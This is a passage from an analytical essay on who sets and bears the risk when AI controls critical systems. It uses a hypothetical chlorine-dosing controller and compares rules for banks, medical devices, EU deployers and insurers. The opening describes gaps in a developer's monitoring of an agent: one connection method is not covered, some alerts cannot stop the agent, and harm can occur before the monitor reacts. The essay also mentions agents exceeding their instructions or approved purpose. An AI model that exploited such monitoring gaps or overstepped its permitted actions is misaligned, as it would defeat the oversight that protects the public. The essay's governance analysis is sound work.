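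The protection also depends on how the software company connects to Astra, which the utility may not know. OpenAI's monitoring for unauthorised actions doesn't cover one of the several connection methods it offers, Chat Completions, in which the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests made through another method, the monitoring can raise an alert but can't stop the agent automatically. Even where the monitoring works fully, it runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before it reacts. A utility that bought the agent from a software company would have to ask which method the company used and whether it might switch to another.

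The safeguards can also create hazards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that they may flag legitimate work as misuse, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through another company's software stops. Although stopping is a sensible precaution against a cyberattack, it could be dangerous if the agent had closed one valve and was about to open another.

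A safety case for the model as a component would name the version and the connection, state how often the model exceeds its instructions in a defined type of task, and list the changes that would invalidate this claim. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases into its process. Sharing them could help deployers, but a case written to support OpenAI's release decision would mainly concern disasters that kill thousands of people, while the utility needs a claim about accidents that kill five.

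The utility does not yet have a defensible figure for how often a general-purpose model would order a dangerous dose of chlorine, so the cautious assumption is that every order could be dangerous. On that assumption, at 35,000 doses a year, a cut-off circuit that fails once in 1,000 times would let through 35 overdoses a year. The limit is one in 500 years. The utility can let the model draft the maintenance plan for an engineer to check, but it has no basis for letting the model control the chlorine.

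## How regulated sectors assign responsibility for the risk

At the hypothetical water plant, the utility chose the limit and its operations director accepts the residual risk, but its customers are the ones who could be poisoned. Who would compensate them depends on contracts, insurance and the law. Other sectors divide these roles differently. Aviation regulators set a numerical limit themselves, bank regulators leave the limit to each bank, and medical regulators judge one product at a time.

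| | Who sets the limit | Who accepts the residual risk | Who could suffer harm | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American bank using a model | The bank | The bank's management | Shareholders, customers and, if a large bank fails, the wider economy | The bank first |
| Hospital using an AI medical device | The regulator, for a stated use | The regulator, then the clinician and patient | The patient | The hospital, clinician or manufacturer, if the law holds them liable |
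| Water utility using an AI system | The utility, within its sector's rules | The utility | Its customers | The utility, and perhaps the developer |

### Banks and the models they can't fully explain

Banks have relied for decades on models that many of their managers couldn't explain. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some of these models badly underestimated how likely losses were to happen together. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, responded with joint guidance known as SR 11-7.

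The guiding principle of the Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk was "effective challenge", which it described as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. These people need the right incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer has the wrong incentive if their bonus depends on the launch, lacks competence if they can't follow the statistics, and lacks influence if they are a junior analyst whom managers ignore.

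SR 11-7 let banks use models they couldn't see inside. If a supplier kept its code secret, the bank could rely more on changing the inputs to see how the output moved and on comparing the results with another model's. It could, for example, raise a loan applicant's income by 10% and check that the predicted chance of default didn't go up. The OCC (2011) also warned that banks can reduce model risk but not eliminate it, so they should limit how they use a model and monitor it. A bank might let a new model approve loans only up to $10,000, which limits the harm from a mistake just as a physical cap on the chlorine dose does.

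On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and still recommends validating suppliers' models. It says that, for some models, interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical than evaluating the model's underlying theory. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it if the bank gives more attention to the model's limitations and adds suitable controls.

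The larger change is that the guidance has less force. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or engage in an "unsafe or unsound practice". But in August the OCC and FDIC adopted a stricter test for what counts as such a practice, according to PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026). It is now harder for those two agencies to act on that ground against the banks they supervise than it was when SR 26-2 came out.

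SR 26-2 also defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". If a credit model wrongly refuses reliable borrowers, the harm seems to count only to the extent that it costs somebody money, although other laws protect applicants from discrimination. A water utility that used this definition might measure a model's risk by the potential cost of lawsuits rather than the potential number of deaths.

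### The exclusion of generative AI and agents

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because, the agencies explain, these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". SR 26-2 therefore still covers a machine-learning model that scores loan applications, but not a generative chatbot that advises customers. Banks have to use their own risk management practices to determine suitable controls for the excluded systems.

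The exclusion makes sense because validators often check a credit model by comparing its predictions with what borrowers later did, and an agent's decisions may have no such record. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) argues that regulators were right to remove a framework that didn't fit, but that failing to replace it is dangerous. This warning seems fair, because the exclusion left banks with the least specific guidance on the systems whose behaviour is hardest to predict.

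The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the three agencies would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Examiners didn't wait for that request, and by June they were asking banks about suppliers, human oversight and "kill switches", according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, got their own set of questions and risk tiers in September.

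On 4 November the OCC published a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers. The lowest covers tools that people fully control and that use no sensitive data. The highest covers systems that act partly or fully on their own and could seriously affect customers or finances. Consequences matter more than technical sophistication, so a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

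Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that examiners may treat anything an agent does outside its approved purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. At the water plant, this would mean investigating the AI for exceeding its permitted dose even when the higher dose happened to be right. The utility would then learn about the weakness before it hurt anyone.

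The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, and banks don't have to define a separate appetite for AI risk. Each bank still sets its own risk limit. A bank that outsources its AI generally remains accountable for it, even when the supplier built the product on a model from a company that the bank has no contract with.

In September the three agencies and the regulator of credit unions proposed new guidance on suppliers that would make accepting residual risk a separate part of the process. National Law Review's *Proposed Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that a bank that lacked the bargaining power to negotiate better terms could leave some risk in place if this was consistent with its risk appetite. The proposal isn't final. The agencies extended the comment period to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment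 Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

The reference to bargaining power is realistic, since a small bank can't dictate terms to a large AI company. But weak bargaining power only explains why a risk remains and doesn't reduce it. A bank that can't get the information it needs from a supplier may not know whether the risk is within its risk appetite.

Letting banks set their own limits works best for losses they can count and repay. In a hypothetical case, an AI agent makes a million payments a year and sends 10 of them to the wrong account, at an average loss of $2,000. The bank loses $20,000 a year, finds most of the errors quickly and reimburses its customers. Letting banks set their own limits works less well if hundreds of them use the same AI provider and it fails, because no bank had the authority to accept a risk to the whole economy.

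### Medicine decides twice

American law requires the FDA to weigh a medical device's probable benefit to health against its probable risk of injury, under the conditions of use on its label. The stated use matters because the same device's benefits can outweigh its risks in one use but not another.

Suppose an AI tool detects 90% of strokes on brain scans and wrongly flags 5% of healthy scans. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 patients in an emergency department, where one in five has had a stroke, and for 1,000 people in a general screening programme, where only one person in the whole group has.

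| | Emergency department | General screening |
|---|---|---|
| People who have had a stroke | 200 | 1 |
| Strokes the tool finds | 180 | About 1 |
| False alarms | 40 | About 50 |

A regulator could reasonably approve the tool for the emergency department and refuse it for screening, where nearly every alarm would be false.

Most AI devices reach the American market by a shorter route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA then relies partly on its earlier acceptance of the older device. This route has the same weakness as requiring an AI system to be at least as safe as what it replaces, because it depends on how good the older product was.

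After a device is approved, a clinician still decides whether it suits a particular patient, and the patient can usually refuse. The UK Supreme Court addressed the patient's role in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9 to 10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor didn't mention this, partly because she thought that women who knew would choose a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks, including those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant, so that patients can decide whether to accept them.

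AI can weaken both decisions. Clinicians tend to follow an AI system's wrong suggestions, as the experiments with radiologists showed, so their approval may add little protection. American law addresses part of this problem by exempting some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device only if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The hypothetical hospitals' blood thinner system might qualify if it used a short, readable formula, but probably not if it were a black box.

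The patient's decision is harder to protect. A doctor can explain a known 2% risk of bleeding, but nobody can give the patient a figure for a hidden fault. The doctor can at least say that the figure is unknown and offer the usual way of setting the dose. A water utility can't offer its customers a similar choice, because they all drink from the same supply.

### Infrastructure operators as buyers

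techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* reports that most operators of essential services buy AI rather than build it, so the purchase is a valuable point at which to check the system. techUK is the trade body for Britain's technology industry, and its members include companies that sell AI. It has an interest in presenting regulation as a matter of better purchasing. But it also lists "who owns AI risk end to end" among the areas that need attention, and wants the government to map where operators use AI and who is responsible for it. An industry body would have little reason to ask for such a map if the answers were already clear.

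A buyer has the most influence before it signs. At that point the water utility can insist on notice of updates, access to test results, prompt reports of incidents at other plants, and a way to leave the contract. It should also check how much the developer would pay after an accident. The American Banker article says vendors limit their liability to 12 months of fees. If the utility pays £200,000 a year and an overdose costs it £50 million, such a limit would leave it to cover 99.6% of the loss.

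A contract between the two companies can't take away the victims' legal rights. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a family could claim compensation from the developer without proving negligence, but would still have to show that the software was defective and caused the death.

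The EU's AI Act also gives duties to deployers of high-risk systems, starting on 2 December 2027 for systems such as the dosing controller. Under Article 26, the utility would have to:

- Use the system according to the developer's instructions.
- Assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- Make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative.
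- Monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the developer and the authorities if following the instructions could still create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.
- Report serious incidents to the developer and the authorities.
- Keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace.

These duties would prevent some bad arrangements, such as making a night operator responsible for an AI she isn't allowed to switch off. But Article 26 doesn't require the utility to choose a limit or decide whether the residual risk is acceptable, because Article 9 gives that judgement to the developer. The utility could follow every instruction without learning how often the developer expects a fatal overdose.

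The division changes if the utility turns a general-purpose AI system into a chlorine controller. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The utility would then take on the developer's duties, including judging the residual risk, even though it did not build the model and cannot inspect it properly.

Water customers have little part in this. The Act requires deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, but setting a chlorine dose isn't a decision about any particular person. The Act also exempts critical infrastructure from its fundamental rights impact assessment and from the right to an explanation of individual decisions. As a result, someone refused a loan may learn more about the AI involved than a water customer would.

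### What insurers' refusals show

Insurers have started to limit their cover for AI. Verisk drafts standard policy forms for American insurers. Since 1 January 2026, its wording has allowed them to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which pay when a business injures somebody, according to the American Banker article. The exclusion is optional. It might not affect a small dosing controller, but it could affect an agent that writes the plant's maintenance schedule.

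Other insurers have begun to cover the performance of AI systems. Munich Re has done so since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a similar product with insurers at Lloyd's of London. These policies can pay out when a system's measured performance falls below an agreed level. The insurer can test performance in advance, which is much easier than estimating the chance of a rare disaster. Insurers publish few prices for this cover, so outsiders can't use them to learn much about the risk.

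A risk that nobody will insure may still be well understood. Standard American home insurance excludes floods, even though engineers have mapped the chance of flooding across much of the country, because a single flood can damage thousands of homes at once. In other cases, an insurer may refuse because it has no record of past claims and can't set a defensible price. Knight would call this uncertainty rather than risk.

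AI can create the same problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 water plants that use the same dosing system. It knows that each plant will have a fatal overdose once every 500 years on average, at a cost of £50 million. It therefore expects two claims a year, totalling £100 million, and charges each plant £300,000 a year to collect £300 million. The insurer would profit in an average year, but one faulty update could cause overdoses at 100 plants. The claims would then total £5 billion, almost 17 years of premiums. The insurer could refuse cover for that reason alone, even though it knows the average risk exactly.

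An insurance policy also doesn't prove that anyone has calculated the risk. Suppose an insurer charges one plant £150,000 a year and promises to pay no more than £5 million per overdose. If the plant has one overdose every 500 years, claims cost the insurer at most £10,000 a year on average. If it has one every 50 years, they cost at most £100,000. The insurer makes money either way, so it doesn't need to know which rate is right, even though one overdose every 50 years is ten times the plant's limit.

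The utility should therefore ask an insurer why it has refused. If the insurer has no data on this kind of system, the utility has reason to doubt its own estimate. A refusal because too many of the insurer's customers use the same model is little evidence about this plant, but it should worry the government.

### The people who bear the risk

In "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk" (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer how much risk society accepts by looking at the risks it already lives with. He compared the chance of death per hour of various activities with their benefits and concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones, such as electricity supply. Britain's HSE makes a much smaller distinction, since its upper limit for workers is ten times its limit for the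 public.

Starr's method assumes that if people put up with a risk, they find it acceptable. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested this in 1978 by asking people directly, and participants thought the existing risks of most activities were too high. The assumption fits water customers particularly badly, because they rarely have a choice of supplier.

Few surveys ask people how much risk from AI they would tolerate. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu did so for self-driving cars in "How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?" (2019). They asked 499 people whether they would accept different rates of traffic deaths, with some groups judging self-driving cars and others judging cars with human drivers. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars to be equally tolerable. Half of the respondents wanted a risk about a hundred times lower than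 the existing one.

By that standard, a car only 10% safer than the average driver, as in RAND's early-introduction scenario, would fall far short. Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes would be just about enough if deaths fell by the same percentage. But answers to hypothetical questions can change with the wording, and these respondents didn't have to consider how many people might die while developers worked to meet a stricter standard.

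More recent polling shows a general preference for caution but doesn't measure how much risk people would accept. In spring 2025, Gallup asked just over 3,000 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. 80% chose the first option and 9% chose the second. Someone who chose the first might accept one fatal overdose every 500 years, or only one every 50,000 years.

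Even a good survey wouldn't show that a majority can fairly impose a risk on the people most likely to be harmed. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the position that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. He allows exceptions, since nobody could drive or heat a house if that right were absolute. In "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), he argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but nearly all of them benefit from being able to drive.

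Hansson's test reveals a problem that the plant's numerical limit misses, although "fair" and "advantage" are arguably as open to dispute as "reasonable" is in ALARP. Suppose the AI saves £500,000 a year in chemicals and staff time. If the utility passes this on, each of its 500,000 customers gains £1 a year in return for an average risk of death of 1 in 50 million. If the shareholders keep the money and the old system already disinfected the water effectively, the risk of poisoning is the same, but the customers bear all of it and get almost nothing in return.

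The people living closest to the plant have a stronger complaint, because they may face a hundred times the average risk for the same £1. The utility could spend some of the savings on a storage tank that dilutes the chlorine before it reaches them, and promise compensation without requiring proof of fault. It could also publish its limit and its estimate, and let customers question both before the operations director signs.
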